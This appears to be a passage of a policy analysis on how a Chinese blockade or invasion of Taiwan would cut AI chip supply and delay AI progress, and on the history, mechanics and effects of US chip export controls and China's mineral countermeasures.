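For each weekly turn of the games, the team worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and economy. Natural gas ran out in about ten days in every scenario. Without resupply, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted twenty.

The team also calculated what would happen if nothing got through. By week nine, the coal would be gone and electricity production would be at 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). All manufacturing, including chips, would have stopped by then, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025). With bigger fuel stocks and other preparations, electricity production would still be at 80% in week eight. If Taiwan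 instead replaced more of its coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables, it would be down to 20% by then.

Outside help also made a large difference. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost. In one game with American convoys, electricity fell to 35% of normal and then recovered within the 20 weeks, but Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships. Convoys would help much less if China bombed the power grid.

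These games measured cargo and electricity, so their results for chips are indirect. Taipei could give fabs priority when electricity was at 35%, so some might keep running. But a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, and one missing chemical can hold up the whole line. Fabs would probably stop before the national electricity supply fell too low to run them.

Two of the five free-play games also ended in general war, with missiles hitting the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan. A planner who assumes a blockade would leave the fabs intact therefore also assumes that neither side would escalate.

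### Plans to disable the fabs

Some strategists have proposed that Taiwan destroy its own fabs if China invades, or threaten to. Yadav and Reason doubt that the threat would deter Beijing, which cares about Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. Carrying out the threat would wreck the island's economy and hand Beijing a propaganda victory, since it could say it had tried to save the industry. If the advice to destroy the fabs came from Washington, Taiwan might take it as a sign that American forces weren't coming.

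They find sabotage more credible. Someone could damage a few critical items, such as the photomasks that carry a chip's pattern, without destroying the building. Taiwanese officials seem inclined to agree. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said that even if China got hold of the "golden hen," it would not lay golden eggs.

A third proposal is to evacuate the engineers whose knowledge isn't written down. Yadav and Reason think an evacuation is unlikely. It would succeed only if the organizers correctly identified the people nobody could replace and those people were willing to return when needed.

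China might be unable to use the fabs even without sabotage. Chinese buyers already cannot get ASML's most advanced machines, and an occupied TSMC would lose the maintenance and parts that keep its machines running. Destroying the fabs may therefore be unnecessary to deny them to China, and it would lengthen the interruption for everyone else from months to years.

### Installed chips and new chips

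Losing Taiwan's chip production would cut off most of the supply of new AI accelerators, but it would not reduce the computing power of those already in place.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and is on trend to double that every year, adding 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second. If a cutoff reduces new supply to 15% of the trend, the world adds 15 units in the first year and 30 in the second. It has 115 units instead of 200 after one year, and 145 instead of 400 after two.

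If the stock of compute would have grown by a factor of g each year, but only a fraction f of new supply remains, the stock after n years is 1 + f(gⁿ − 1) times its starting size. The ratio of this stock to the trend falls toward f over time, so with 15% of supply left, the world would eventually have about 15% of the compute it expected.

The world's AI computing power is more than doubling each year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would provide the same capacity. Its *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation. Its *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and that total capacity grew by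 a factor of 2.6 in the latest year measured. If growth continues at 2.5 times a year, the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

The table shows what would happen if a cutoff began on January 1, 2027, and 15% of new supply survived. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, since they hardly matter while the stock is growing so fast. The last two columns use an invented retirement rate, assuming that 10% of the stock wears out or gets switched off each year.

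| End of year | Trend, no retirements | Cutoff, no retirements | Trend, 10% retired | Cutoff, 10% retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| 2027 | 125 million | 61 million | 120 million | 56 million |
| 2028 | 313 million | 89 million | 296 million | 79 million |

Two years after a cutoff, the world would have a little over a quarter of the compute it had expected. Retiring old chips reduces total compute by about 5% if production stays on trend but by 12% after a cutoff, because fewer new chips arrive to replace them. In practice, owners would keep old chips running for as long as they could find spare parts.

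These figures are rough. Most of the uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and growth may already be slowing. But the effect on computing power depends much more on how much chip supply survives than on how many chips exist today. Ignoring retirements, the stock of chips after two years would be 16% of what the trend predicts if no supply survived, and 48% if 38% of it did. The 38% comes from Bloomberg Economics, which estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips. That is too optimistic for AI, because much of the remaining capacity makes other products, and AI accelerators depend on Taiwanese packaging. TSMC makes about nine tenths of AI logic and does about nine tenths of the packaging, so 15% is a generous guess for the share of supply that would survive in the first year.

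Losing Taiwan's chip production would have little noticeable effect on AI computing power for the first three months. Epoch assumes that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation, so data centers would still be installing chips that had left Taiwan before the cutoff.

### Factories that could fill the gap

TSMC's plants in Arizona are the closest substitute, although a blockade would cut their chips off from packaging in Taiwan. In 2025 TSMC agreed to add four more fabs there by 2028, two years ahead of its earlier schedule, and it later agreed to buy land for at least five more, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation. American customers had been slow to commit because chips from Arizona cost over 25% more and were a generation behind those from Taiwan. Taiwan's government has an unofficial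 rule that the newest process must be introduced in Taiwan first. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes the Trump administration's goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips with domestic production by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible."

Samsung has leading-edge fabs in South Korea and is building a fab in Taylor, Texas, where its first customer was Tesla. Intel makes leading-edge chips in the United States. In 2025 the American government took a 10% stake in Intel, and Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company and agreed to work with it on AI chips. Both Intel and Samsung now sell 2-nanometer products, so their technical gap with TSMC is smaller than it was.

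To move a TSMC design to Samsung, however, Nvidia's engineers would have to rework it for Samsung's process, order new masks, and then wait while the fab learned to produce it with few defects. Nvidia would also be competing for capacity with every other company that had lost TSMC. It is now the world's most valuable company, so AI chips would probably get the available capacity, although in 2023 skeptics could argue that Apple would outbid Nvidia. There still wouldn't be enough capacity. Mickle reports that even after $200 billion of planned investment, the United States will have only about 10% of the world's chip production in 2030.

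Packaging looks like the hardest step to replace, since no other company does it at TSMC's scale. But it is simpler than making leading-edge logic, so money and a few years might be enough to build replacement capacity. In a blockade, a packaging plant outside Taiwan would do more for AI than another fab, because chips made in Arizona already need somewhere outside Taiwan to be packaged.

Memory would be a smaller problem in a blockade, because the main suppliers are in South Korea and there would be more than enough memory for the few logic chips available. For a wider war, Bloomberg Economics assumes damage to port capacity in Japan and South Korea and estimates that the South Korean economy would shrink by 23% in the first year. Samsung's fabs and memory plants would then be at risk, and many of the world's fabs would lose Taiwanese materials.

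### How long recovery would take

Estimates of recovery range from months to about 15 years, mostly because they assume that different things have been lost.

| What has been lost | Rough time to recover |
|---|---|
| Power and supplies, with fabs and staff intact | Months after a blockade ends |
| Taiwan's fabs, with many of the engineers safe abroad | Several years |
| The fabs and most of the engineers | A decade or more |
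| The whole cluster of fabs, suppliers and engineers | Up to 15 years |

The estimate of months comes from Bloomberg Economics and applies to exports from undamaged fabs that have stood idle. The estimate of several years is about how long new fabs take in peacetime with experienced staff. TSMC allowed roughly three years for its four extra Arizona fabs, and it could send engineers from Taiwan to help. Without those engineers, another company would have to rediscover how TSMC gets so few defects, which is why some specialists expect a lost decade even with unlimited money.

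The 15-year estimate dates from when TSMC was still building its first Arizona fab. In that estimate, global output falls to early-2000s levels because Taiwan's suppliers are assumed to be as hard to replace as its fabs. The estimate covers all chips, but AI developers need only some kinds and can pay more than most buyers, so AI could recover well before car and phone makers. The best guess seems to be that AI chip supply would take several years to recover after an invasion that wrecks the fabs, and less than two years after a short blockade that doesn't.

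The estimates also do not define recovery. If the cutoff in the worked example ended after two years and the old fabs resumed production where they left off, the world would have about 164 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, against 781 million on trend. It would be roughly 20 months behind, and it would stay behind unless production then grew faster than before. If other countries had meanwhile built enough capacity to supply the full trend from 2029, the world would be only about four months behind by the end of that year.

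### From lost compute to delayed AI

How much this would delay AI depends on how closely progress follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's measure of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

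Their model has two parts. The time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute, E, and get harder as the easy ideas run out:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ governs how much extra experiments help, and β governs how quickly ideas become harder to find. If compute grows steadily, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. More chips therefore help both in training and through better algorithms. Since compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates over the period, under the model their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizon.

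As a partial test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share much the same algorithms. A single straight line relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line may bend at the top.

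Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects that an AI with a one-month time horizon will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. These projections assume peacetime, and compute keeps growing throughout. Losing Taiwan's chip production would slow growth far more abruptly, though perhaps for less time.

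In the worked example with retirements, after a two-year cutoff the world has the compute it would have had after six months on trend. If progress follows compute exactly, AI would be about 18 months behind schedule. The delay is slightly shorter if progress also depends on researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labor and find that halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would slow progress by about 90%, and the remaining 10% of normal progress would come from hiring. The two years would then bring about eight months of normal progress, leaving AI about 16 months behind schedule.

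This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The model covers one company's research compute, which could keep growing after the total stock of chips stops growing if the company takes a larger share. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If they could buy or rent much of the rest, they could stay near the trend for a year or more, leaving everyone else short of chips. But Google and Meta would try to keep their own.

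The model also rules out what its authors call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that chip supply stops mattering much. If that process had begun before the war, a cutoff might barely delay it. But a forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, points out that once AI systems do the research, the amount of research depends on the compute available to run them. A cutoff would then limit the number of automated researchers as well as their experiments.

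On the other hand, the delay could be longer if returns to compute are diminishing. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon under OpenAI's projections grew from two years to seven. A company would need more chips for each further improvement, so every missing chip would delay it more.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the case for a long delay in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They list the steps needed for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, estimate the chance of each step if the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these chances to get 0.4%. Their estimate includes a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they expect would cut TSMC's output for AI for many years.

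Removing the risk of war from their calculation would raise the result only to about 0.6%. The 30% chance of derailment is still reasonable on its own. At a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of a blockade or invasion over 20 years is 64%, so 30% implies that about half of such conflicts would delay transformative AI until after 2043. That share could easily be too high. A war in 2028 that set progress back four years would leave more than a decade to catch up, and a delay of that length would be decisive only if the war came close to the deadline.

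Most of this evidence fits a delay of one to two years if the cutoff lasts about two years, and of several years if the fabs are gone. The delay could be shorter, mainly because AI systems may already be doing much of the research by then.

### Economic losses and the money for AI

A cutoff would also hurt the economy that pays for AI. Mickle obtained a confidential 2022 study by the consulting firm McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association. The study compares with the two most severe Bloomberg Economics scenarios as follows.

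| Estimate | Event | US output | Chinese output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Loss of Taiwan's chips | −11% | −16% | not reported |
| Bloomberg Economics | US–China war, first year | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade lasting a year | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |

The war Bloomberg modeled would cost about $10.6 trillion, more than the first year of Covid or the 2008 financial crisis. Its economists added up the effects of missing chips, lost trade and falling markets, assuming that an industry's output falls in line with its supply of chips. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the world would lose over 15% of its output. The industry study's estimate for the United States may be worse because it is based on something closer to a complete stop, but outsiders can't check this.

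Bloomberg warns that its figure for the United States could be too low, because American markets and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI. The largest technology companies account for more than 30% of the S&P 500. The data-center boom has also begun to need outside money. By mid-2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

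A crash would have little effect on chip purchases in the first months, when there would be few chips to buy, but it would slow the recovery. New fabs and packaging plants cost tens of billions of dollars and need customers who will commit to years of orders. Investors would hesitate to fund them without knowing whether Taiwan's fabs might reopen. AI developers that depend on new investment could fail or sell themselves to richer companies. Owners of existing accelerators might do well, because they could charge more rent for scarce chips as long as customers could still pay.

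### Whether the United States or China would lose more

Each of the estimates above has China losing more of its economic output than the United States. Compute is a different matter. According to Epoch, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2. (Epoch works from customs records, so smuggled chips could make China's real share somewhat larger.)

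The United States would therefore start a cutoff with about seven times as much compute as China, but it has more new supply to lose. American developers get nearly all their accelerators through Taiwan. China gets some of its accelerators through Taiwan but also makes chips at home, and export controls have pushed it to make more.

Suppose compute in the United States and China would have grown 2.5-fold a year, and that after a cutoff the United States would keep 15% of its new supply. No source gives the share China would keep, so the table shows results for three possible shares.

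| China's surviving supply | US lead at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.2 times | 7.2 times | 7.2 times |
| 50% | 7.2 times | 5.0 times | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 7.2 times | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

On these assumptions, the American lead shrinks but lasts at least two years. The results are more alarming in the forum post mentioned above, which runs a simulation with the fictional companies of *AI 2027*. New supply for the American company falls by a factor of 12 to 18, while Chinese compute keeps growing fivefold every year. If China has also stolen the leading American model, an invasion in November 2026 leaves the United States only eight months ahead.

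The result depends on China's growth continuing undisturbed, which looks unlikely. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to leave Chinese manufacturers 30% short of chips even after Beijing stops exporting its own. China would also lose access to foreign equipment and parts that its fabs still use. Bloomberg's estimate for the United States leaves out critical minerals, which China would probably stop selling immediately. Losing them could delay the replacement fabs that the American recovery depends on.

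The United States would lose more new compute, while China would suffer the larger economic loss. A short cutoff would favor the United States because it would still have the larger stock of AI chips. The longer the cutoff lasted, the more it would favor whichever country could make accelerators without Taiwan, and China has had more reason to prepare for that. China would gain most if it captured working fabs and kept them running, but that would require cooperative engineers and foreign maintenance.

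### Who inside a company would lose chips first

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* divides a developer's use of chips into research, training and running models for customers. No large developer has yet lost most of its expected chip supply, so any prediction of how one would divide its remaining chips among these uses is a guess based on its incentives.

If computing power ran short, AI companies would probably cut their customers' share last. Customers bring in money just as investors are becoming scarce, many have contracts, and in a war some of them would be military. Training the next large model would probably be the second priority, since a company that stopped would expect its rivals to continue. Research, which also uses many chips, would therefore probably be cut first. Whitfill and colleagues assume, in one version of their forecast, that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research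 and development compute and experiments take the rest.

Safety work is spread across these uses. Tests for dangerous capabilities have some protection, because companies have promised to run them before release and they use little compute compared with training. Monitoring of deployed models would continue as long as the models had customers. Alignment research is more exposed, because it earns nothing directly and few published policies commit a company to any amount of it. It would probably shrink early unless the company had already reserved compute for it.

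A very large training run needs many chips working together for months, so without new deliveries a company might decide that its next model was no longer worth attempting. The chips set aside for that run would then be free for other work. Safety teams could ask for them, but so could product teams, whose customers would by then be paying much more for each hour of use.

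## How export controls escalate and what they change

Export controls cut off chips only to chosen buyers, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would cut them off to nearly everyone. The United States has changed its controls on AI chips about a dozen times since October 2022, sometimes to loosen them, and China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms makers need. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such controls give careful developers more time or mainly intensify the rivalry between the two countries.

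### How a chip control works

BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, keeps a list of goods that need a license for certain destinations. In October 2022 it added categories for advanced AI chips and for computers containing them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Whether a chip falls in the first category depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it does per second times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

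The 2022 test also measured how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips. A designer could slow those connections without reducing the chip's computing speed and keep selling to China. In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), sellers also had to notify BIS before exporting some chips below the new limit.

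When a seller applies for a license, officials start from a policy for the destination country. They presume approval for some countries and weigh certain less powerful chips for China case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). They presume denial for other advanced chips going to China, or to any other country under an American arms embargo. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a seller also needs a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

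Many of these chips never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad with American technology as American. It still claims authority over a chip after a foreign company builds it into a board or server. In December 2024 BIS added two more rules of this kind and put high-bandwidth memory on the list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

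Officials can't follow every chip, so enforcement depends heavily on sellers. BIS expects sellers to learn who their customers are, who owns those customers and what the chips are for, and to hold back a sale if the answers look suspicious. It can put offenders on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. The US government has reportedly also hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

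### Four years of reversals

| Date | American move | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New chip test, more than 40 countries covered, Chinese-owned companies covered anywhere | Tighter |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made goods covered | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licenses worldwide and quotas for most countries | Tighter |
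| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Chips such as Nvidia's H200 considered for sale to China | Looser |
| March 2026 | New worldwide licensing plan announced, then withdrawn | Tighter, then looser |
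| July 2026 | Controls eased for the United Arab Emirates | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The first four moves came under Joe Biden. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible." The AI Diffusion Rule, which went furthest, let eighteen allies buy freely, while embargoed countries could expect a refusal. Every other country had a default quota of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip.

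Donald Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened chip controls. In May 2025, the month companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The following January, BIS (2026) ended the presumption of denial for chips with limited memory speed and a TPP below 21,000. This allowed Nvidia to seek licenses for the H200 but left its newer Blackwell chips off limits. Trump has since suggested that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, once better chips exist.

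The March 2026 plan was the shortest-lived. Commerce called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" while drafting a plan that was stricter than that rule in places. A company that wanted 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). The department withdrew the plan a little over a week later, after the American AI industry objected (Tom's Hardware, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*).

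These reversals seem to have come more from trade bargaining and quarrels inside the government than from any change of mind about AI. BIS, a Commerce agency, unusually described its November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Nvidia's sales. But according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump put off tougher chip limits because he didn't want to "insult China" just before his November trip there.

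### The rule of November 16, 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers over the internet, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had noticed the problem by October 2023, when it asked for comments on how to treat cloud computing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023).

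BIS responded with a rule on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies' own operations in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS monthly. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licenses, except those to preapproved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

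The limit on renting applies worldwide. A supplier needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the capacity counts even if a middleman rents it on the Chinese company's behalf.

Dividing the limit by the power of one chip gives its size:

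12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The allowance covers fewer chips if they are newer. Even at January's limit of 21,000 TPP per chip, it would run out at about 570 chips. By comparison, the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed a buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Such a cluster is too small to train a leading model. TPP is trillions of operations per second times bit length, so 12 million TPP means 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that peak speed, which is typical for training, the chips would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about ten times higher. A Chinese company could rent smaller amounts from several operators to serve customers or run separate experiments, but the chips in one large training run have to work together, and BIS counts linked data centers as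 one.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If an operator in Malaysia installed its processors legally and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. Operators that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. BIS doesn't define "significant," but lawyers at A&O Shearman think it probably includes anything over 12 million TPP.

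Sellers must get enough information from a foreign data center to know who its customers are. If the operator won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about any forbidden use. Forbidden uses include a non-Chinese startup training a model for a Chinese company. The main exception is for systems that only rank or recommend things, such as those behind online shops and social media feeds, and it doesn't cover anything that generates text or images.

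BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says that some of these rentals have broken its rules since 2023, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies in that position to report themselves.

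The November rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its quotas and its control on exporting the weights of closed models. BIS had never enforced the quotas or the weight control, so little changes in practice. But the government had briefly planned to use export law to help companies protect their weights.

### Minerals and the trade truce

China has mostly responded by restricting exports of materials. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and ordered stricter checks on graphite. It put export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the tariff war, and widened them that October, after the American affiliates rule. Rare earths have many uses, including powerful magnets for motors and weapons, so the damage would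 have spread well beyond chips.

China's mineral controls worked better than a court challenge or a protest would have. According to the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), they helped make Washington back down in 2025. After Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, each side paused its latest controls, and Beijing suspended the minerals ban until November 27, 2026.

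On November 24, three days before the ban was due to return, China's Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to January 27, 2027. The Chinese state media article *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) called this a sign of continued goodwill. But the suspension covers only part of the 2024 notice. China still forbids exports to American military users, and its general licensing system still covers the minerals.

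| Measure | Status | Until |
|---|---|---|
| US–China tariff relief | In force | January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Suspended | January 10, 2027 |
| American affiliates rule | Suspended | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended | January 27, 2027 |
| China's ban on exports to US military users | In force | No end date |

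The American suspension originally ran to November 9, 2026. A notice summarized in PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026) extended it to match the rest of the truce.

The truce was under strain by the end of November. China's Commerce Ministry said the remote-access rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures. The day after China extended its minerals suspension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, were pressing for stricter chip controls. Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami in mid-December, giving them one more chance to settle terms in person before January 10.

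Beijing has reasons to wait before reimposing its rare-earth restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV that Trump was Xi's "best option" because others in Washington wanted more controls. Reimposing the restrictions would wreck the truce and probably strengthen the people who want them. The truce therefore looks more likely to get another short extension than to collapse suddenly, although each extension gives companies only weeks of certainty.

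### What controls have done to Chinese AI

Export controls must account for some of the United States' sevenfold lead over China in compute, but American companies also spend far more on data centers. *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data-center vendor Introl, claims that the controls widened the gap. The gap could have widened without them, because the American data-center boom was happening at the same time.

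Rented capacity is a little easier to estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China lost all of it, the delay would depend on how fast its compute was growing. With a share s lost and growth by a factor of g a year, the setback in years is

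ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln g

If China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's does, losing a quarter of it sets China back about four months, and losing a third sets it back about five. If China keeps half of the rented capacity through licenses, small contracts and evasion, the setback is about two months.

These averages may understate the effect on the best models. Chinese companies have more reason to rent chips they can't buy at home, so the quarter they rent probably includes much of their most advanced hardware. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they couldn't legally import. His post fits what American officials have alleged about Moonshot, though it isn't independent confirmation.

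Smuggling is harder to measure because the public evidence comes mostly from individual cases. Taiwan indicted nine people in 2026 over Supermicro servers smuggled to China. Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data center that China Telecom uses. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. American officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China, which it denies. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that money would buy about 120,000 chips, so even one large intermediary could noticeably change the totals.

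Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. At 2.5-fold annual growth, closing a sevenfold gap would take a little over two years. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was good enough that American officials discussed restricting Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained it partly on the outputs of American models, using Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he was right, the controls failed to keep Moonshot from using American chips, and a company can save compute by training on the outputs of a competitor's model. K3 would then not be evidence that a developer can do without American chips.

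### Whether controls help safety

The safety argument for export controls is that a competitor with fewer chips needs longer to catch up with a developer that has stopped to fix a problem. But the remote-access rule would add only about four months, less than the shortest delay in Karnofsky's Magma scenario.

The controls also hold back only some competitors. The company most likely to overtake OpenAI is Anthropic or Google, and restricting sales to China doesn't reduce either company's chip supply. American developers could use a lead over China for safety if they first agreed to slow down together, or if their government made them. Otherwise, competition among them would probably use up the lead. This weakens the case for controls, though American developers would find it easier to agree to slow down if China were two years behind than if it had caught up.

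Nvidia has argued the opposite since at least January 2025, when it warned that the Diffusion Rule risked "squandering" America's technological advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Chinese developers that can't rely on American chips have to help build an alternative. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027.

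The chip controls have probably sped up China's move toward self-sufficiency, but they didn't start it. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the AI controls, and its regulators proposed keeping Chinese chip designs out of foreign fabs on their own initiative. China is also still some way from self-sufficiency. Most other large Chinese technology companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training, and controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Huawei can produce, however much its customers want.

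Self-sufficiency would also weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan, its need for TSMC's chips. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years might accept that risk to slow China down now, but the tradeoff looks much worse for someone who expects it in ten.

Controls can also damage the trust that an agreement on AI would need. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen since the Nvidia scandal. She said that Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to, and she gave this more weight than Chinese resentment of the controls.

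The reversals in US export controls have probably done more harm than either a strict or a loose policy would have. China invests in its own chips because it can't count on American ones, but it still gets some American chips, so the American lead is smaller than it would be under a strict policy. Chinese negotiators also have little reason to offer concessions on AI in exchange for a rule that Washington might soon reverse.

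### How a policy shock differs from war

A government can reverse a trade control almost as quickly as it can impose one. China restored legal access to gallium with a notice from one ministry, whereas a destroyed fab would have to be rebuilt. A safety plan that calls for abandoning the next training run in either case would overreact to most trade disputes.

Buyers also see many controls coming. News of the remote-access rule leaked months before BIS issued it, and by November 12 Chinese AI companies were trying to lock in capacity at overseas data centers. Nvidia told operators that month that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. So a control often has less effect in its first months than its text suggests, and compute in the target country may even jump just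 beforehand.

How useful a stockpile is depends on what is in it. A drum of gallium will be as useful in three years as it is now, and chipmakers need very little of it. But AI chips lose relative value quickly. If a developer's needs grow 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile that meets this year's needs will cover only 40% of next year's. Rented capacity is worse, because a new rule can apply to chips that are already running. The Chinese companies that rushed to sign contracts in November may find in February that their suppliers can't get licenses.

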